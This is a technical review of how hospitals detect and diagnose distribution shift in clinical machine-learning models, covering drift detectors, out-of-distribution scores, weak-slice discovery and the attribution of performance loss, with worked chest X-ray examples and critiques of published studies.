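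The reported benefit is hard to believe. AUC during the pandemic was reportedly 0.44 higher than with the unchanged model. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. Yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives figures, and the detector found no shift for the pandemic as a whole. The 0.44 may be a misprint or use a different scale, so it isn't a reliable guide to what a hospital can expect.

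The researchers also seem to have tuned the settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit. A hospital would have to choose the settings in advance, and Subasri and colleagues say that each new task needs its own settings. Testing every day for 18 months means about 550 tests. At a threshold of 0.01, five or six of them would raise false alarms even if nothing had changed, and each could trigger an unnecessary update.

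### Steady AUC and more false alerts

The performance of real models does not always decline over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, and left all six unchanged during testing. The data covered 189,775 cases and four test years (2018 to 2021) at a community hospital, and 180,976 cases and three test years at a heart and diabetes centre.

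In this study, AUC did not change significantly between any two years for any of the six models, even during the pandemic. The study did not test a label-free detector, but an accurate one would have had to predict this result.

At the community hospital, though, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, false alerts would have risen from about 10 to more than 15 per 100 patients. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations. Alert rates at the heart centre stayed level.

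A test on the model's outputs would probably have detected this increase. Whether it was harmful depends on the measure. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used *net benefit*, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the true ones:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false alerts among $N$ patients, and $p_t$ is the predicted risk at which the model raises an alert. The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so one true alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. Five more false alerts per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit only as much as missing one case of sepsis in about 700 patients, so it is unsurprising that net benefit did not change significantly. Nurses who have to answer 50% more false alerts might judge the change differently.

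At the community hospital, calibration also changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect the labels explain the difference. They identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, and kidney injury from laboratory criteria, which are less likely to change with coding habits. If they are right, part of the apparent drift came from changes in how diagnoses were recorded rather than in the model's predictions.

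A steady model is also an opportunity to test a detector for unnecessary alarms, as researchers did with D3M.

### Whether the data change first

A detector's alarm is most useful if it comes before the model's performance drops. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, describe changes in hospital data as an early indicator of changes in performance. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The hospital switched from version 9 to version 10 of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard set of diagnosis codes, during that period.

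The method reduces each admission to three numbers, estimates their distribution for each year, measures the distance between every pair of years, and places the years on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The researchers also trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested it on all 12 years, and made a second map from the results. On both maps, the years formed an early group and a late group. Models trained on data from one coding system generally did worse on data from the other.

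The association is believable, but the order of events does not support an early warning. Recall (also called sensitivity) split between 2013 and 2014, a year before the data split between 2014 and 2015. Anonymisation also makes each admission date uncertain by up to a year, so the order of the two changes is uncertain.

The statistical test adds little evidence, because it compares the two groupings as if the 12 years could come in any order, although neighbouring years usually resemble each other. Given that the data split after the seventh year, a single split in performance anywhere from the fifth to the ninth year gives a p-value below 0.05, so two unrelated changes near the middle of the period would look significantly associated. A yearly map would also be too slow for most alarms, and a hospital already knows when it changes its coding system.

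*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) has finer data on timing. The study followed four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The systems predicted transfer to intensive care, sepsis, a diagnosis in specialist clinics, and bad outcomes after a scan. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

All four got worse, and calibration usually changed before AUC. Kopanitsa measured it with the *calibration slope*, which is the $b$ in

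$$\text{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A slope of 1 with $a = 0$ is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. For the intensive care model, the slope fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. If the reported intercept of −0.36 comes from the same fit, a predicted risk of 80% in the later period corresponded to a true risk of about 65%. The imaging model was an exception, with a larger loss of AUC early on.

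The proposed warning signals are the share of expected inputs missing when the model makes a prediction and how late the data arrive. Both are much simpler than a two-sample test. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse in months with more missing inputs, while changes in patient demographics were almost unrelated to calibration. Hospitals can count missing fields immediately and with little effort.

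But the hypothesis was that these signals would "precede or co-evolve with" the loss, and a signal that only moves with the loss gives earlier warning only because it doesn't require waiting for labels. For the intensive care model, that wait was just one to three days. The diagnostic model would benefit more, because its labels took two to eight weeks, but the association between its loss and late data was too weak to distinguish from zero. Two quantities that both worsen over 18 months also tend to correlate even if neither affects the other, although Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusts for time.

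Kopanitsa, the paper's only author, set no alarm threshold and measured no false alarm rate. The paper doesn't name the systems, and Kopanitsa describes it as a conceptual and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation. It makes a good case for logging missing and late data, but doesn't show how well an alarm based on them would work.

### Live monitoring in radiology

Reports from live use are scarce. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, itself a simulated feasibility study, says that hospitals often rely on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes more systematic monitoring at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, covering 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week.

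Every week, the team compares scanner settings and patient demographics with development data, using control charts and tests such as KS and chi-squared. The system also raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before. Staff can report errors at any time, and each algorithm has an annual review.

The problems the team describes came to light in simpler ways. Weekly runs of one brain-imaging algorithm dropped to zero because someone had changed the text description of a scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. A prostate algorithm also stopped receiving images after a change in the technical infrastructure. In a third case, a sudden rise in use came from one new user who was opening the wrong results.

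In the most instructive case, which involved a real shift in the inputs, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on images from new CT scanners. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and no pattern was obvious until the 2024 annual review, when the team traced them to large images and thin slices rather than the scanners themselves. The algorithm ran for over an hour on some of these images before failing, while a specialist could do the whole job by hand in a median of 44 minutes. The hospital stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

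All these failures were visible, because the algorithm produced nothing or somebody noticed unusual use. Cook and colleagues do not describe a case where a distribution test revealed a silent loss of accuracy, and they don't count false alarms or missed shifts. Still, a hospital setting up monitoring should probably begin with run counts and failure rates, which are easy to collect and revealed several problems here. For three of the algorithms, the hospital they describe also saves the specialists' corrected outlines, so it gets labels from normal work.

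### Accuracy in the field

| Study | Data | Natural shift | Signal | Performance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kore and colleagues | 239,235 X-rays, one hospital system | COVID-19 | MMD on image features and outputs | Average AUC steady | Alarm without a fall in the average |
| Subasri and colleagues | 143,049 patients, seven hospitals | Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests | MMD on outputs | Fell for several patient groups | Alarm and fall both present, lead time unknown |
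| Cabanillas Silva and colleagues | 370,751 cases, two hospitals | Ordinary change, COVID-19 | No label-free detector | AUC steady, more false alerts at one hospital | No alarm to time |
| Fernández-Narro and colleagues | 239,246 admissions, one hospital | New diagnosis codes | Yearly map of the data | Fell across the code change | Order of events unclear |
| Kopanitsa | 1.8 million predictions, four systems | Ordinary change | Missing and late inputs | Calibration fell, then AUC | Signal before or with the fall, no alarm tested |
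| Cook and colleagues | 17 algorithms in live use | New scanners, changed scan descriptions | Run counts, failure rates, weekly tests | Some algorithms failed or stopped | Signal once the failure had begun |

Detectors have been fairly good at finding large shifts in large samples. They responded to the first wave of COVID-19 in two kinds of data, and to real rather than simulated changes in laboratory practice. They did much worse with only a few hundred patients or a modest change in the patient mix.

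One case, the Toronto laboratory changes, clearly supports the idea that alarms predict harm. In another, the Mississauga X-rays, a detector raised an alarm but no loss was measured. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of alarms signal harm. The hospital studies also cannot isolate harmless changes as cleanly as Badea and colleagues, who constructed theirs, because patients, equipment and treatment change together in hospitals.

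None of the six studies reports how many false alarms a detector raises per year of live use. Measuring that would require running a detector with a fixed threshold through ordinary months and investigating every alarm. Several studies instead chose periods with a known upheaval, when almost any alarm looks justified. Missed shifts are even harder to count, because researchers have to look for drops in performance during periods when the detector raised no alarm, and they need enough labels to find those drops in small groups of patients.

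The studies also do not show whether detectors help patients. A lower AUC does not necessarily mean that patients were harmed, and an early alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. To measure the effect on patients, researchers would have to compare outcomes in hospitals with and without the detector, or before and after its introduction.

Hospitals would have to cooperate even to measure a detector's power. If each has about one harmful week a year, as in the earlier example, 20 hospitals would have to run the same detector for a year to observe 20 such weeks. If the detector caught 16 of them, its estimated power would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%.

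## Reading tools that flag single inputs or weak subgroups

The detectors in the hospital studies assessed hundreds or thousands of patients together. Single-input detectors are meant to help a doctor decide whether to trust the classifier on one X-ray. Slice discovery is meant for the staff who maintain the classifier and need to find which kinds of patient it does badly on.

### How a single-input detector scores an image

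Most single-input detectors reduce each image to one number, such as the highest class probability mentioned earlier.

Another common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's internal features $h$ lie from those of the training images:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, a feature that is 5 units from its class average adds 0.25 to the distance if its standard deviation is 10, but 25 if its standard deviation is 1.

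An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If all its members give an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia, they agree that the image is ambiguous. If half say 95% and half say 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data have not settled the answer. Entropy $H$, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread, separates the two cases:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average } H \text{ of the members} + \text{disagreement}$$

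Each score needs a threshold. The hospital can score normal images that the classifier never trained on and choose the value that 95% of them pass. If the hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, the detector will flag about 10 normal images daily.

Several rules together flag more inputs than any one of them alone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any value was extreme, for example beyond the 1% quantile. If such a rule flags the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of normal values for each of the four properties, it can reject up to 8% of normal images.

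On the aerial images described earlier, Almansour and Tonguz also tested six single-input scores with ResNet-18. Each took less than 4 milliseconds per image but separated the new collection from the familiar one only moderately, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz report false positive rates of 83% to 88% at a true positive rate of 95%, but do not say which collection counts as positive. The scores therefore either missed most of the new images when they flagged 5% of the familiar ones, or flagged most of the familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones.

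### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A detector that flagged every unfamiliar image would still miss some errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with small photographs in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. As they raised the brightness in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. The network still recognised a cat in one of the brightest images, but it misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog.

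The researchers then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every image from the unfamiliar set and accepts all others. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, so that the network could not be right about them, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose two of the day's 200 X-rays show a disease the classifier has no category for, and the classifier is right on 90% of the rest. It would make about 22 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch two of them.

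Such a detector can also reject many correct predictions. ResNet-18 was right on 84% of the images in one of the new aerial collections. A perfect detector would reject the whole collection, discarding more than five correct predictions for every wrong one.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, therefore counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. This is the better standard for the hospital, which can apply it to any detector once it has labels. Guérin and colleagues found that detectors ranked differently under the two standards. They also recommend excluding misclassified training images from the data that define "normal". For one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

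Dario and colleagues run three separate checks in sequence. The first is a rule about operating conditions, such as whether the aircraft is inside the permitted approach path. The second looks for unfamiliar images, and the third examines the network's internal features for signs of error. The rule is easy to neglect, and only 64% of the training images in their runway collection met the stated operating conditions. A hospital could similarly use the scan's record to reject knee X-rays, or children's X-rays if the classifier is meant for adults.

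*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also checking, after the network has run, whether the internal features that its predictions rely on are present. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer.

Dario and colleagues evaluate a monitor by the dangerous cases it removes, the dangerous cases it lets through and the safe cases it wrongly rejects. Suppose the X-ray classifier makes 20 errors in a day and the monitor flags 30 images, 12 of which were misclassified. The monitor removes 12 errors, misses 8 and sends 18 correct results to a doctor unnecessarily.

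### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to recognise unknown ones. A feature distance measures whether the classifier's features for an image are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the choice among known classes is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

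A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on images of dogs. The training task did not require separating dogs from cats, so the network's features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.54.

Confidence scores also failed often. The researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on the networks' outputs missed over 60% of unfamiliar images. For a language model that judges how two sentences relate, these scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other text collections.

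The usual remedies have costs or gaps:

- An extra class for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar images resembled its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests with new classes, but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.
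- Ensembles agree more as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- Larger networks helped, but slowly. The largest one tested still had over 5% of what the researchers call irreducible error.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because Li and colleagues estimated this error with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features, and a more flexible classifier might separate the two better. The broader result is still convincing, because the detectors also performed much worse than the linear classifier.

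How much this matters to a hospital depends on how it uses the score. Li and colleagues count a low confidence score on a familiar but ambiguous image as a failure, but a hospital looking for likely errors would want that image flagged. The dog that looks like a cat is a problem for either use, because the network may be confident and wrong. For mild changes, such as images from another hospital, the researchers would often prefer a model that handles the new images well to one that only flags them.

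Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, presents *Decodable but Not Detectable* as complementary to this argument. In one test on scanned documents, a detector scored an AUC of 0.33, worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also in the detector's reference data. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.91.

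Across 19 corrected tests, detectors without labelled examples of both groups still did worse than a classifier that had seen such examples, which separated the groups with AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00. A hospital that tests a detector by holding out a disease should check that the disease is missing from both the training data and the reference data.

These error rates come from photographs, text and aerial images, so they do not predict how often a detector will fail on chest X-rays.

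### Why single flags and batch alarms do not replace each other

A hospital can build a batch detector by counting flags, but the count detects only shifts that push more images past the threshold. If the threshold flags 5% of normal images, 16 or more flags among 200 X-rays would be significant at the 5% level. But if the share of portable images rises from 5% to 30%, a detector whose reference data include portable images may still score each one as normal. In an unrealistic extreme case, 200 copies of one ordinary X-ray would produce no flags.

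A batch test can also detect a shift when single-image scores are weak. Suppose the scores of new images average 0.8 standard deviations above those of familiar images, and both follow a normal distribution. The AUC is then 0.71, and a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images catches 20% of new ones. The average of 16 scores varies a quarter as much as a single score, so a test on that average detects the shift about 94% of the time. This may be why some batch tests worked well on windows of 16 aerial images while the single-input scores did not.

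The batch alarm gives no definite information about any one patient. On a day with 60 portable images instead of 10, no test can identify which 50 are extra. If the classifier is right on 70% of portable images and 91% of the rest, it makes about 18 errors on the portable images and 13 on the others. Withholding every portable result would remove those 18 errors and 42 correct results, but leave the other 13 errors.

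### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery searches labelled data for subgroups, or *slices*, on which a model does badly. *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that describes each slice by a rule, such as "age 5 to 18 and living in the Midwest".

1. Run the model on labelled cases and mark its errors.
2. Search the values of single features, and combinations of up to three, for groups with an above-average error rate.
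3. Calculate how likely a random group of the same size would be to contain at least as many errors.
4. Keep the groups for which this probability is low.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 labelled X-rays. Ten of those errors are among the 40 portable images of patients over 70, where we would expect four at the overall error rate. A random group of 40 from the same 1,000 X-rays would contain 10 or more errors only about 0.4% of the time.

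The number of groups searched makes this result less convincing. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute and 760 defined by two. Even if none of the attributes were related to errors, a 5% threshold could flag around 40 of these 800 groups as weak, and about three would look as bad as the one above.

The subgroups also overlap, so a long list may describe only a few separate problems. In a collection of frog calls, Ackerman and colleagues found an average of 771 weak subgroups in data with only about 20 errors.

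### Confirming a suspected weak group

The worst group found in a long search usually looks worse than it is, because the search tends to pick groups that did badly by chance in that sample. To confirm that a group is weak, the hospital should write down the group's definition, collect new labelled images that fit it, and test the classifier on them once. If the hospital chose only images the classifier got wrong, the test couldn't measure how well the classifier performs on the group.

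By the sample-size formula given earlier, the hospital needs about 33 new images to distinguish a 25% error rate from the normal 10%, and about 250 if the true rate is 15%. A group that makes up 4% of the X-rays supplies eight a day, so collecting 33 images takes about four days and collecting 250 takes about a month. If the hospital checks five groups, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test to 1%, which requires somewhat more images.

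### What people conclude from a slice

Image collections often lack attributes to build rules from. Tools such as Domino and PlaneSpot instead cluster images using a numerical summary of their content and the model's errors. A person then has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these clusters. They showed 15 computer science students the top 20 images from each of several slices. Each student wrote 12 descriptions of groups on which an object-recognition model seemed to do badly. For each description, the researchers looked for matching images and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object.

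| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The percentages exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found too few images matching them. They also seem to have drawn the matching images from the same collection that the tools had searched, so they may have counted some of the original errors again. That would make the descriptions look more accurate than they were.

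A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. Such descriptions were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. A description can fit most of the images and still be wrong. Suppose an X-ray classifier is wrong about 30 of 300 patients with pacemakers, which is its normal error rate. A tool that collects 15 of those errors in one slice will make the classifier seem worse on patients with pacemakers than on others.

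The students often disagreed as well. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices and all different for 30%. The study was small and used everyday objects such as broccoli and skis. Radiologists might interpret X-rays better, but the pacemaker problem would remain because it comes from how the images are selected.

### Using weak groups to predict a loss of performance

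Ackerman and colleagues also use weak slices to monitor a deployed model without new labels. If a larger share of new cases falls into the slices, the model will probably make more errors. They test whether each slice's share has grown and correct for the number of slices with the Holm procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

They tested this on census records, the frog calls and 568 mammography images. To simulate a decline in accuracy, they resampled the data so that misclassified cases became more common. The method detected the increase when it was large enough, but the relative increase had to be much larger for the frog calls, where the model initially misclassified only 2% of cases, than for the other two datasets.

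This test favours the method. About 94% of the original errors already lay in at least one slice, so repeating them made the slices grow. The test does not show whether the method would detect new kinds of error outside those slices.

The method also assumes that the error rates within the slices stay about the same. Better portable scanners could therefore cause a false alarm, as with the selector method of Amoukou and colleagues. If the classifier gets worse on portable images while their share stays at 5%, the method raises no alarm because the slice has not grown. A hospital that monitors slices this way should keep labelling a few random images from each one.

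## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to do

The alarm is correct on the day when 60 of the hospital's 200 X-rays come from portable scanners instead of the usual 10. But the staff still need to know why the images changed, because faulty data, new machines and sicker patients can all cause the same alarm, and each needs a different response.

### An order for the checks

The hospital should start with causes that it can check quickly and without labels.

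| Check | What to look at | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Missing fields, record counts, units, duplicates, late data | Not needed |
| Devices and software | Change logs for scanners, image processing and the classifier | Not needed |
| Patient mix | Age, ward, source of referral, reason for the scan | Not needed |
| Prevalence | Laboratory tests and admissions for pneumonia | A few, to confirm |
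| Relation of outcomes to inputs | Error rates on similar images before and after the alarm | Needed |

The search for a cause starts with data faults because they can look like any other cause. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, applied a model that predicts hospital readmission to a second hospital, where its accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their analysis pointed to one variable, the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently from their records. Because the hospitals served different populations, this fault could easily have been mistaken for a change in patients. After the researchers corrected it, they no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs in any subgroup.

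Such faults can go unnoticed for months. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a computer scientist describes a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The fault was discovered only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

To check the software, the hospital can send 50 stored reference images through the live system. The images are always the same, so if the outputs differ from the saved ones, something in the software has changed. If the outputs match, the scanners may still have changed, and the radiology department should know whether it has installed or updated any.

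To check whether the patient mix has changed, the hospital can compare new and old images from similar patients, such as portable images from the same intensive care ward. If the difference disappears, a change in the mix explains the alarm. Laboratory tests for respiratory infection can help show whether prevalence has changed, because they don't depend on the scanner or the classifier.

The relation between inputs and outcomes comes last because checking whether it has changed requires labels. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, give an example from online retail, where a model predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign brings in many young customers, and the model remains accurate. Then a competitor's campaign makes young customers less loyal, and the model becomes less accurate. Both events change the inputs and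 can set off the same alarm, but someone in the marketing department might tell them apart.

### How correlated features mislead

If the detector tests features one by one, the hospital can start with those that have the smallest p-values. With a domain classifier, it can examine which features the classifier relies on. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Their domain classifier correctly ranked age as the most important feature.

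Real changes are rarely this simple, because features depend on each other. The next table shows two explanations for the 60 portable images. Each cell gives the number of portable images and the total.

| Ward | Before | More intensive care patients | New portable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 8 of 10 | 59 of 73 | 8 of 10 |
| Other wards | 2 of 190 | 1 of 127 | 52 of 190 |
| All | 10 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

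A test on scanner type gives the same result whether the hospital has more intensive care patients or its wards are using portable scanners more often. If there are more intensive care patients, the scanner alarm is a side effect, because about 80% of intensive care images were portable before and still are. Tests on age, ward and image contrast would probably fire too, giving the hospital four alarms with one cause. A domain classifier might rely on just one of these features, so its feature ranking would not identify the cause either. To distinguish the two explanations, the hospital has to compare the share of portable images within each ward before and after the shift.

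*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that when one feature changes, every feature that depends on it changes as well, so a method that examines features separately attributes the shift to all of them. The paper's solution is to use a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and test each variable for change given its direct causes, as in the comparison within wards. But someone has to draw the graph, and the data alone generally can't show whether it is right.

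A feature may also change without mattering to the model. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, KS tests flagged two variables, but the model did not use one of them, and that variable had no effect on the outcome. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) avoids such alarms by testing whether a feature's contribution to the model's loss has changed. The method calculates the loss with and without the feature, for many combinations of the other features, on old and new data, so it requires labels for both.

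### Telling prevalence from a change in the images

Images have no columns for age or ward, so the hospital may not have a list of features to test. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses only the images and the classifier's outputs to distinguish a change in prevalence, a change in the images (covariate shift), and a mixture of the two.

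1. Run KS tests on the classifier's outputs and an MMD test on image features. The features come from a network trained without labels. Continue only if one of the tests fires after Bonferroni correction.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the outputs, and resample the reference data to match it.
3. Repeat the MMD test. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is prevalence.
4. If it remains, the images have changed. Repeat the KS tests on the outputs. If they fired before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

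The method depends on the two tests having different strengths. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-ray data. With 250 mammography examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

With 500 images in the window, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts on average. For mammograms, the scanner figure comes from 250 examinations with four images each. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. Even with 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 85% of them overall and only about 76% in one of the two chest X-ray collections.

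These are good results for a method that uses no labels, but the researchers created every shift by resampling, so each one fitted one of the three categories. The method cannot identify a changed relation between images and diagnoses, so a hospital with that problem could get a wrong answer or no alarm. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information such as age and sex to help with this.

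A wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful correction. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, the hospital can correct each predicted probability $p$ by multiplying its odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.10/0.90}$$

This correction turns a 20% probability of pneumonia into 49%. Suppose instead that prevalence is still 10% and a new scanner has made the classifier give higher probabilities to everyone. The outputs could look much the same, but the 20% would already be too high, and the correction would make the error much larger.

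### Dividing a loss of performance

Once labels show that performance has fallen, the hospital can ask how much of the loss comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the classifier's error rate is still 9% on fixed-scanner images but has risen from 30% to 40% on portable images. Portable images have also increased from 5% to 30% of the total. The overall error rate has therefore risen by 8.25 percentage points, from 10.05% to 18.30%.

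Cai and colleagues divide such a loss by comparing old and new data on the inputs they have in common. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the old and new distributions of inputs. The shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is large only where both are large. In the example, it contains 90.4% fixed and 9.6% portable images. The method then moves from the old conditions to the new ones in three steps.

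| Mix of images | Error rates for each type | Overall error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10.05% | |
| Shared | Old | 11.02% | 0.97 |
| Shared | New | 11.98% | 0.96 |
| New | New | 18.30% | 6.32 |

The middle increase, 0.96 points, comes from a changed relation between images and diagnoses. The other two come from the changed mix of images. With real images, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are unknown, so the method trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of old and new images. It then weights each old image by the classifier's estimated probability that it is new, and each new image by the estimated probability that it is old. The weighted images reproduce the shared distribution.

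Cai and colleagues match each part of the loss in performance to a remedy. If the loss arises between the old mix and the shared one, the new data contain more of the hard cases already seen in training, and giving those cases more weight in training may be enough. A loss between the shared mix and the new one points to cases that were rare or absent in training, which may require new labelled examples. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model may need new labels or a variable that was missing.

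They tested this on US census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The relation between employment and the full set of inputs may therefore not have changed. Similarly, the higher error rate on portable images might arise because those patients differ in ways that the label "portable" does not describe.

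The division also depends on the method, though all three methods account for the full 8.25 points. Singh and colleagues change the whole mix first and the relation second. Zhang, Singh and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the changes could have happened.

| Method | Changed mix | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 7.29 | 0.96 |
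| Singh and colleagues | 5.25 | 3.00 |
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues | 6.50 | 1.75 |

The methods disagree because portable images became both more common and harder, and 2.5 points exist only because both changes happened. No calculation can assign those points to a single cause, so a hospital should report which method it used. It should not base a decision on a difference of one or two points, because with 100 random new labels, the standard error of the new error rate alone is almost four points.

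If the reference data contain no portable images, the old error rate on them is unknown, so the methods in the last two rows have no baseline for comparison. The shared-distribution method still works, but it leaves out portable images and attributes the whole loss on them to a change in the mix.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the US Midwest, after removing many of the older ones, and tested it in the South. The model's Brier score, a measure of error, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available patients from the South or on patients from both regions together.

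Singh and colleagues also search for subgroups with large losses. The user sets the smallest group worth finding and the largest tolerable loss, and the test looks for any group above both limits. It then lists variables as candidate explanations for the loss. A variable stays on the list unless the data rule it out, so a smaller sample produces a longer list. The search needs a lot of data. With 8,000 simulated records from each side, it found a changed relation in a subgroup in only 56% of trials, though this was still better than MMD's 6%.

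### Choosing a response

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a failing system, depending on the level of risk. The cause matters as much as the risk, because a response that fixes one problem may not help with another.

| Finding | Response | When the response fails |
|---|---|---|
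| Cause unknown, serious harm possible | Send affected images to human review and investigate | Reviewers only glance at the images |
| Fault in the data | Repair it and rerun the affected images | The fault also affected older data |
| Loss began with a new version of the classifier | Roll back to the old version | The patients changed at the same time |
| Only prevalence changed, or probabilities are too extreme | Recalibrate | The classifier also ranks patients worse |
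| Loss limited to one device or group | Restrict use there | Staff cannot recognise the group in time |
| Lasting change in the relation, confirmed by labels | Retrain and validate again | The change soon reverses |
| Change in the data, no loss beyond the tolerance | Continue, with extra labels | The labelled sample was too small |

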